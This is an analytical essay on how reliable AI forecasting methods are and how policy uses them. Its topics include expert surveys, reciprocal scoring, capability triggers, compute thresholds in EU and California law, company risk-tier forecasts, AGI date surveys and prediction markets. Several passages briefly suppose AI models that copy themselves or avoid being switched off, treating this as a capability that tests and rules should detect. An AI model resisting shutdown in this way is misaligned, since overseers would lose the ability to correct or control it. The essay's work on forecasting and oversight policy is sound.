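One reason for such weak results is that much of the groups' disagreement was about timing, and most of the relevant dates are far beyond 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outdo people at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups' estimates of a severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 and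 30 percent.

Another reason is that someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can't coherently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher.

The participants spent only about ten minutes on most of the questions, and the researchers did not ask how several events together would change their views. A combination might settle more than any single crux. One question, whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, probably has an answer already, because in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported. The median concerned participant's estimate of catastrophe was 20 percent if AI succeeded and about 24 percent if it didn't, so even this achievement would have settled very little.

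### Getting better questions from interviews

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for cruxes in a more structured way. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for an event that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by, say, 2030 and would change the extinction probability a lot. The interviewee gave a new probability assuming the event had happened, and the interviewer asked for another event by 2050, and then by 2070. The resulting chain of events is a *conditional tree*.

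The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of them alongside the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The tree questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions.

The ninefold improvement is still small in absolute terms. One of the best questions for 2030 asked whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5 percent of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It reduced the raters' uncertainty by an average of 3.55 percent, while the best platform question reduced it by 0.28 percent. Raters also spent a minute or less on each question, and the method was expensive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce one or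 two questions each. Anyone can now forecast four of the most informative questions, together with the question about 2100, on Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question that nobody will settle in their lifetimes. The problem is worse for questions about catastrophes, because a forecaster who will be paid for accuracy only if the world survives earns the most by putting the risk at zero.

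*Reciprocal scoring* judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that don't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who thinks the others are competent and hard-working should expect their median to be near the truth, so the best strategy is to forecast as accurately as possible.

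But other strategies can earn forecasters just as much. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. Zero takes no effort, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three say zero, they all win, and nobody gains by being the only one to do the work. The method therefore depends on forecasters expecting at least some of the others to make an effort, which is why the researchers want people with good track records.

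A June 2021 study tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, a second could win them for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a third had its prizes drawn at random. The first two groups were almost equally accurate on their central forecasts, and both beat the third. The first group did slightly better than the second at forecasting full ranges of outcomes.

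This shows that people work harder when their score depends on a good panel. It is weaker evidence about distant questions, because every question resolved within four weeks and anyone could look up recent figures. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, also points out that participants predicted the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters rather than a group like their own, so they may have assumed that the superforecasters would be right. After reviewing more than 25 such methods, he concludes that the evidence doesn't yet justify using them in policy, and he recommends scoring against real outcomes wherever possible. Even a small chance that someone will check an answer can preserve the incentive to answer honestly, so an organiser with 50 questions could promise to settle five, chosen at random.

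The main danger is that forecasters all make the same error. In the summer of 2020, Karger's team asked two groups of accurate forecasters to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 and how much various policies would reduce them. The groups ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their median forecast for deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. A forecaster who had expected 317,000 would have lost money by reporting it, unless she thought the other group expected it too. In a later survey, seven of 19 respondents admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

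This is a serious weakness for AI questions, since forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Two groups drawn from the same pool would probably err in the same direction, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for agreeing. Organisers could recruit the groups from different fields and ask each person for a private estimate as well as a prediction of the other group's median. A large difference between a person's estimate and prediction would be a warning.

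### When a later panel settles the question

Organisers can also use a future vote to settle a question with no clear outcome. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that each description best matched reality. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose it.

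The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability, and the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid description.

The difference can be large. Suppose that 90 percent of the panel would vote for "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 10 percent would if it weren't. An expected share of 23 percent then implies a 16 percent chance of rapid progress, since 0.16 × 90 + 0.84 × 10 is about 23. If the panel were more divided, with shares of 60 and 20 percent, the same answer would imply a chance of only 7.5 percent. A vote for "rapid" also wouldn't mean that everything in the description had happened, because panelists had to pick the closest of three descriptions. An official who wants a probability should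 ask for one directly, and use the predicted vote only to give people a reason to think carefully.

### Rules that wait for a measurement

Sometimes a government can avoid forecasting when AI will reach a given capability. Suppose it wants inspectors in place before any AI model has a task time horizon of 1,000 hours, or about half a year of a skilled person's work. It could guess the year and write it into law, or it could start putting inspectors in place when the measured time horizon passes a lower level, the *trigger*.

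The trigger has to leave enough time for everything that follows. In this invented example, hiring inspectors and giving developers time to prepare takes 12 months. Testers need two months to publish a result, and up to three months may pass between tests, so the total delay is 17 months. If the task time horizon doubles every *d* months, then

highest safe trigger = 1,000 hours ÷ 2^(17/d)

The last column of the table shows what happens if the drafters assume the slowest rate and set the trigger at 180 hours.

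| Doubling time | Growth in 17 months | Highest safe trigger | Inspections start, with a 180-hour trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.4-fold | 186 hours | Just in time |
| 129 days | 16-fold | 62 hours | 6.5 months late |
| 104 days | 31-fold | 32 hours | 8.5 months late |

At a doubling time of 129 days, models would already be completing tasks of about 2,900 hours when the inspectors started work. A trigger of 32 hours would be safe at all three rates, but inspections would begin about a year and a half early if growth were slow. The added safety might justify starting early, though the firms paying for inspections may disagree.

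A trigger therefore still needs a forecast, but only of growth during the delay. That is much easier than forecasting a date that may be five or ten years off. But the 17-month delay is longer than the 12 months over which Epoch tested its curves for AI progress. A government that hired a core staff in advance and cut the preparation time to six months would shorten the total delay to 11 months. The safe triggers would then range from 107 to 336 hours instead of 32 to 186, so a wrong guess about growth would matter less.

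The measurement can also fail because all of these triggers lie above 16 hours, the longest that METR's current tests can reliably measure. A single new model might jump from below the trigger to near the danger level. Developers may also add to the delay by using a model internally for months before anyone outside tests it.

A good trigger is a result that would change people's minds. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that AI progress would speed up at least threefold before 2029. The median was 20 percent for the experts and 8 percent for the superforecasters. On the condition that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects by 2027, the medians were 20.5 and 18 percent. A better-than-human score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have changed the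 forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected it. But even assuming a threefold speed-up, the two groups disagreed strongly about the chance of extreme effects on society, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year.

People who disagree about a risk may still agree on a trigger. The median sceptic in the 2023 project gave a 1 percent chance that testers would find the self-copying and shutdown-avoiding abilities by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. The sceptic would expect almost no burden from a rule that takes effect only after such a finding, and the rule would protect against the case that worries the concerned participant. But if the rule takes 17 months to start, a finding that a model can already avoid being switched off would come very late. The drafters would need an earlier trigger, such as success at one of these abilities in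 a laboratory test.

### Whether accuracy on near questions carries over

These techniques rely on a link between the near and the distant future. A crux helps only if people have correctly judged how it bears on the distant event, reciprocal scoring needs a panel whose skill extends that far, and a trigger needs a measurement that precedes the harm. The obvious way to decide whose judgement to trust is to check who has been right so far.

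That did not work in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved with their estimates of risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, yet the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

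This doesn't prove there is no link, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill. If only 30 percent of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3), which is hard to tell from zero with 169 participants. The resolved questions also covered only about three years.

Better evidence will come in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Most of the 2023 project's cruxes will also have resolved by then, so researchers will be able to check whether participants change their estimates as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if it is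 right about AI in 2030.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be valuable even if accuracy improved only for questions one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake. That is a good reason to work on near questions, but it doesn't help an official choose today between estimates of 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

The official may not have to choose between the two groups. One sceptic in the 2023 project argued that a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying call for the same policy. Suppose the official averages the groups' final estimates, 20 percent and 0.12 percent, and would act on any risk above 1 percent. The concerned group then needs only about 4.4 percent of the weight, since 0.044 × 20 + 0.956 × 0.12 is about 1. Few people could be confident enough in the sceptics to give the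 concerned group less than that. The decision is much harder for an official who would act only above 10 percent, because equal weights give an average of almost exactly 10 percent.

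## Where current practice goes beyond what a method has shown

An official who reads the 2023 study can see that nobody has scored either of its estimates of the probability of catastrophe, 20 percent and 0.12 percent. Other forecasts are harder to recognise because legislators, AI companies and planners have built them into laws, safety frameworks and budgets, usually without noting how well the method works over that time horizon.

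A use is *within* a method's record when the method has proved valid on similar questions at a similar time horizon. It is *at the edge* when the scored evidence is thin or comes from shorter horizons, and *beyond* when there is no scored evidence.

### Compute thresholds in law

EU law treats a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, unless the developer can show otherwise. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Legislators who set such a threshold are making an undated forecast that it will keep separating the models that need scrutiny from those that don't, and that regulators will be able to handle the number of models above it.

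That number has grown quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found four models above the EU's threshold at the end of 2023, when negotiators were settling the Act, and about 30 in April 2025. Their forecast to 2028 assumes that the world's AI compute will grow about 4.1-fold a year, that developers will use 40 percent of it to train models for release, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and that they will divide this training compute between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. A thousand simulated runs gave these medians, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

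| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The method has hardly any record of forecasting ahead. Kumar and Manning checked the model against 24 counts from 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell inside its ranges. The check was easy because they had set the model's main assumptions from data on the same years, and four of the counts were zero. The model also estimated 23 AI models above 10²⁵ for the end of 2024, and the real count was 24, but Kumar and Manning had supplied the actual size of that year's largest model.

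The forecast in the 2026 row can soon be checked, but outsiders can't make an exact count because developers keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses in training. If he is right, any forecast that starts from outside estimates, as Kumar and Manning's does, may start from figures that are too high.

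McCandlish's statement also casts doubt on the assumption that compute identifies the models that need scrutiny. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, in line with the Centre for Future Generations' estimate, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ today. backslashN (2026) notes in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, and worries about proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

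Regulators therefore face a tradeoff between a higher threshold, which keeps the number of regulated models manageable but misses capable ones, and a lower one, which covers more models, including many that are no longer remarkable. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ that would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

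A threshold set relative to the largest training run, as in the table's last column, would keep the number of models it covers each year roughly stable without a forecast of compute growth. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, and McCandlish acknowledges that disclosing this hurts companies competitively. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes the data but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

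Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly reply that a threshold is only a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before anyone can test the model, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. A threshold that the Commission revises every year or two is at the edge of what trend extrapolation has been shown to do, and one left unchanged for much longer is beyond it. The projected model counts to 2028 are also at the edge, and a regulator could use them to plan staffing if it considered the whole range. At the 95th percentile, 105 more models would cross the EU threshold in 2028 alone, about twice as many as the medians imply.

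### Company forecasts of the next risk tier

Each company that signs the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines tiers for risks such as help with cyberattacks. For each risk, it forecasts when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code's safety chapter is one way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

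The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The company must give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. It must also reassess its framework at least every 12 months, considering how it expects models to develop over the next 12. The reassessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, but doesn't specifically include comparing last year's estimates with what happened.

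The public documents also contain no estimates that outsiders could compare. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control, but gives no dates. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, receives the full frameworks and may well hold estimates that are not public.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no dates but implies a forecast. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to show that a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move the thresholds. This is a sensible use of a short trend, because the forecast has to reach only as far as the next test. Epoch's comparison of curves covers up to 12 months, so forecasts of test scores this far ahead have been tested. Whether a given score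 means that the model has reached the critical level is a matter of judgement, and nobody has measured how accurate such judgements are.

How a company defines a tier determines whether anyone can forecast when a model will reach it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, defines a cyber tier as solving, half the time, hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose a developer's best model can do three-hour challenges. If that length doubles every 129 days, the model will reach the tier in about six months. Doubling times of 104 days and seven months give about five and ten months, so the developer would still have to choose a trend. Epoch AI estimates that progress on its own capabilities index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, but that progress on METR's measure sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

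OpenAI's highest cyber tier, by contrast, requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. No trend curve can be extended to that threshold, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by weighing all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company couldn't rule that out. A company that forecasts when its models will reach the next tier is therefore also predicting, in part, how cautiously it will judge them.

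Outsiders have the same difficulty. FutureSearch estimated a 78 percent chance that Anthropic would make a qualifying announcement about its next safety level by May 2027, in large part because Anthropic's forthcoming risk reports would give it an occasion to document new safeguards. The question has the advantages of a deadline and a time horizon of about half a year, but the answer may depend as much on when Anthropic publishes a report as on what its models can do.

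Companies can reasonably reply that they see their own models months before anyone else, and that if an estimate is too early, the safeguards are simply ready too soon. But a regulator can't rely on an advantage that nobody measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave the median company a score of 18 percent.

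The AI Office could start a record now by asking each company for its probability of reaching the next tier within 12 months and publishing the average scores later. If ten companies covered four risks each, they would produce 40 forecasts a year. At a correlation of 0.1, these would carry only about as much information as eight independent forecasts, so the record would take years to build. The signatories already meet, and they could make a joint forecast at a later meeting. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 session that covered the safety chapter. Until such a record exists, estimates up to a year ahead for measurable tiers are at the edge of what the method has shown, and the rest go beyond it.

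### Years for the arrival of AGI

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Policy documents sometimes give dates for it. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office, which was preparing the government's AI action plan, that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. It said these systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this as a forecast of AGI and says that, as far as its author knows, no other AI company has an official date.

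That forecast had a time horizon of about two years, rested on the view of Anthropic's chief executive, and came with no probability. Todd's review found that company heads have tended to expect AI advances somewhat too soon. The forecast date is now arriving, and people could disagree widely about how accurate the forecast was. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which few prize-winning mathematicians could have done. Yet METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Anthropic can reply that a government needs warning early, and that its forecast has come much closer than those of people who expected little from AI. That is a good argument for telling officials that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027, with a probability attached, but not for stating plainly that it will.

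Surveys produce later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year, assuming that this happens. The median probability was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The institute's heading for this result leaves out the condition and gives a median forecast "that it will occur by 2050". If the chance of AGI this century is 80 percent and half of that falls by 2050, the chance by 2050 is 40 percent. Experts also gave 2039 as their 25 percent date and 2065 as their 75 percent date, which become 20 and 60 percent once the condition is removed. The chance of AGI would then pass 50 percent in the late 2050s. Combining medians in this way is only approximate, because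 the person with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

The definition requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post describes the standard as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. An official who quotes the date needs to know which standard the panelists had in mind. Because a panel vote settles the question, the date is strictly a forecast of what panelists will think in 2050, when many of today's panelists will have retired.

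Nearer-term forecasts by the same panel give a reason for doubt. The median expert's forecast for the 80 percent task time horizon at the end of 2026 implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, so doubling would then have to slow to about once every three years. The experts may have had reasons, such as doubts about measuring long tasks, but METR's measured trend has shown no such slowdown. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

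Planners for schools and pensions can reply that they need some idea of the next 25 years, and that a survey of hundreds of experts is better than one executive's opinion. The survey does support saying that many experts think AGI by 2039 is a serious possibility, but using 2050 as a planning date goes far beyond the method's record. Another reason for caution is that the dates in the survey of AI researchers differed by 69 years depending on how the question was worded.

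### Long-dated markets and platform questions

People often quote markets on AGI because a price looks more objective than a survey. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, under some agreed definition, and trades at 50 cents in December 2026. A trader who buys and holds it could wait about nine years for the money, and over that time a bond paying 4 percent a year would turn the same 50 cents into 71 cents.

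Under Page and Clemen's rule, a trader will buy "yes" at 50 cents only if they believe the chance is above 71 percent, and "no" only if they believe it is below 29 percent. Everyone in between stays out, so a 50-cent price is compatible with almost any moderate belief. If traders can earn 10 percent a year in a stock fund, nobody who plans to hold the contract until it resolves should trade between 42 and 58 cents, even if certain of the outcome.

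In theory, interest at the 3.25 percent that Kalshi paid on positions in early 2026 shrinks the 29 to 71 percent band to about 47 to 53 percent. But no exchange has a nine-year record of paying interest, rates may change, and no long contract on AGI has yet resolved, so the accuracy of such prices is untested. Traders can also sell early and profit from a change in opinion without waiting for AGI, so the price may reflect what they expect other traders to think next year.

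Forecasting websites don't tie up forecasters' money, but almost none of their forecasts this far ahead have been scored. Few people answer some of their questions, such as the Metaculus question about AI working alone on a Millennium Prize problem. An official should treat a median from so few people as the view of a small, interested group.

It is reasonable to treat changes in these prices as informative even if their level is unreliable. If a contract for 2035 rises from 30 to 45 cents in the week a new model appears, traders have clearly learned something, and an official can use the price as an alert to look into the news. The record does not support quoting it as a 45 percent probability. Quoting a probability is better supported for a well-traded contract on whether a bill passes within the year, provided the official allows for the bias of political prices towards 50 cents, because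 such prices have a long record at that distance.

### A single scenario as a forecast

Policy advocates also take figures from a single modelled future. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check it. Companies would then limit the share used to make models more capable, which starts at 64 percent in the example disclosure. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway phase in which AI improves AI, by a year.

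Nobody could score that estimate directly. If companies adopted the cap, nobody would see how fast AI would have progressed without it, and if they didn't, nobody would see the delay. The same group's earlier scenario, AI 2027, at least made many claims that the group could grade. A legislator who cites "one year" as the benefit of a cap is relying on a method that hasn't been shown to work even for forecasts that can be checked.

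The estimate's main weakness is the inference from less compute to slower progress, and companies could test part of it. A company could give some randomly chosen research teams a quarter of their usual compute for three months and compare their progress with that of the other teams. This wouldn't show how a whole industry would respond over a year, but it would replace one of the guesses with a measurement.

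Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the figure is rough and say that the extra year would most likely not be enough on its own. They can also argue that a model with the wrong dates may still rank policies correctly, because a tighter cap probably slows progress more than a loose one. Scenarios are meant for this kind of comparison of options across several possible futures.

### Power and data centres

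Some plans for assets that last decades extrapolate from a short trend. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. A planner who extends the fourfold growth gets about $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and over $2.5 trillion in late 2029. That is more than double Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1 trillion for global AI capital spending, so growth will have to slow within about three years.

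Epoch gives a reason why growth in the leading developers' compute might slow. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth has come from taking a larger share of that total. If the leading developers hold 40 percent and triple their compute every year, while the total grows 2.25-fold, a rate that Kumar and Manning cite, they would have all of it in a little over three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres.

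A power company's data are smoother than Anthropic's spending data, but the company needs forecasts much further ahead. In the earlier electricity example, with six yearly steps of data, a noise of 0.08 and the widening indicated by Farmer and Lafond's tests, the typical error is a factor of about 1.3 after three years, 1.8 after ten and 4.6 after thirty. Farmer and Lafond tested their formula only up to 20 years ahead, so even the thirty-year figure may be too small.

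Extrapolating electricity use to 2028 or 2029 reaches the limit of the method's track record, and assuming that demand will stay high until a new power station has paid for itself goes beyond it. Planners have a strong reply that construction takes years, so somebody has to order equipment now, and that a shortage is costly too. Electricity can also go to other customers if AI companies stop growing, whereas a building full of specialised chips has fewer uses. A regulator can act on that difference by approving capacity in stages and by making AI companies pay for the power lines built for them even if they don't use them, so that households don't bear the cost if growth slows.

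### When a decision is due and no tested method exists

People who use forecasts beyond their track record often say they have no choice, because a minister must decide this spring and no method has been shown to be valid for 2039. They are at least right that doing nothing also relies on a forecast. A ministry that ignores AGI because nobody can predict its date is in effect assuming it won't arrive soon, and that assumption has no better track record than a survey forecast of the date.

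But the defence works only when a large error in the forecast would not change the decision. Suppose a labour ministry could spend €26 million between now and 2039 on a team that prepares for mass retraining, and the team would save €1 billion if AGI arrived in that time. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of AGI by then is above 2.6 percent. The survey implies about 20 percent, so the ministry would be right to go ahead even if that figure were seven times too high. If another reform breaks even at 18 percent, the ministry needs the survey to be accurate to within two points, and no survey has shown close to that accuracy this far ahead. The official should then choose on other grounds, such as which mistake would be easier to undo.

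The defence also fails when a better-tested question could be used. Officials who set a date for a rule because "experts expect" a capability by then could often instead have the rule take effect when a measurement reaches a set level.

A forecast used beyond its record should carry a label that survives copying into a speech or briefing. METR's template is a good start. It has spaces for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates, the justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. It lacks a space for the method's record, which is the part that readers most need. A label for the panel's AGI date might read:

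*Survey of AI experts, April–May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the middle date if so. This implies about 40 percent by 2050. Nobody has scored surveys of this kind at this distance. On AI test results due within a few years, experts have mostly expected too little progress. Review when the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 come due.*

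That is longer than "experts expect AGI by 2050", and a speechwriter will want to cut it. If there is room for only one sentence, "experts disagree, and many think AGI could come before 2040" reflects the evidence better than any single year.

| Use | Method | Time horizon | Record at that distance | Verdict | Users' best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a well-traded contract on an AI bill | Prediction market | Under 1 year | Good for politics, with a bias towards 50 cents | Within | Needs little defence |
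| Google's alert thresholds | Tests and a short trend | Until the next assessment | Capability curves tested to 12 months | Within for scores, untested for risk levels | Google can test more often |
| EU's 10²⁵ line, revised often | Trend extrapolation | 1–2 years | Long compute series, weak link to danger | At the edge | It is only a first filter |
| Same line, left unchanged | Trend extrapolation | Over 3 years | None | Beyond | Firms need stable rules |
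| Kumar and Manning's model counts | Trend extrapolation | Up to 3.7 years | Mostly checks on the years that set the assumptions | At the edge | The ranges are wide |
| Companies' next-tier estimates | Company's choice | Months to years | None published | At the edge within a year if the tier is measurable, otherwise beyond | Insiders see models first |
| Anthropic's date for powerful AI | One executive's judgement | About 2 years | Company heads' dates have tended to slip | Beyond | Governments need early warning |
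| Panel's 2050 and 2047 for AGI | Single-round survey | Over 20 years | None | Beyond | Better than one person's view |
| Price of an AGI contract for 2035 | Prediction market | 9 years | None, and waiting distorts the price | Beyond | Changes in price carry news |
| One-year delay from a compute cap | Single modelled scenario | Over 1 year | Nobody can score it directly | Beyond as a forecast | It may still rank policies correctly |
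| Electricity demand in 2028–2029 | Trend extrapolation | 2–3 years | Tested on technology costs, not on AI power use | At the edge | Construction takes years |
| Demand over a power station's life | Trend extrapolation | 30 years | None | Beyond | Other customers can use the power |
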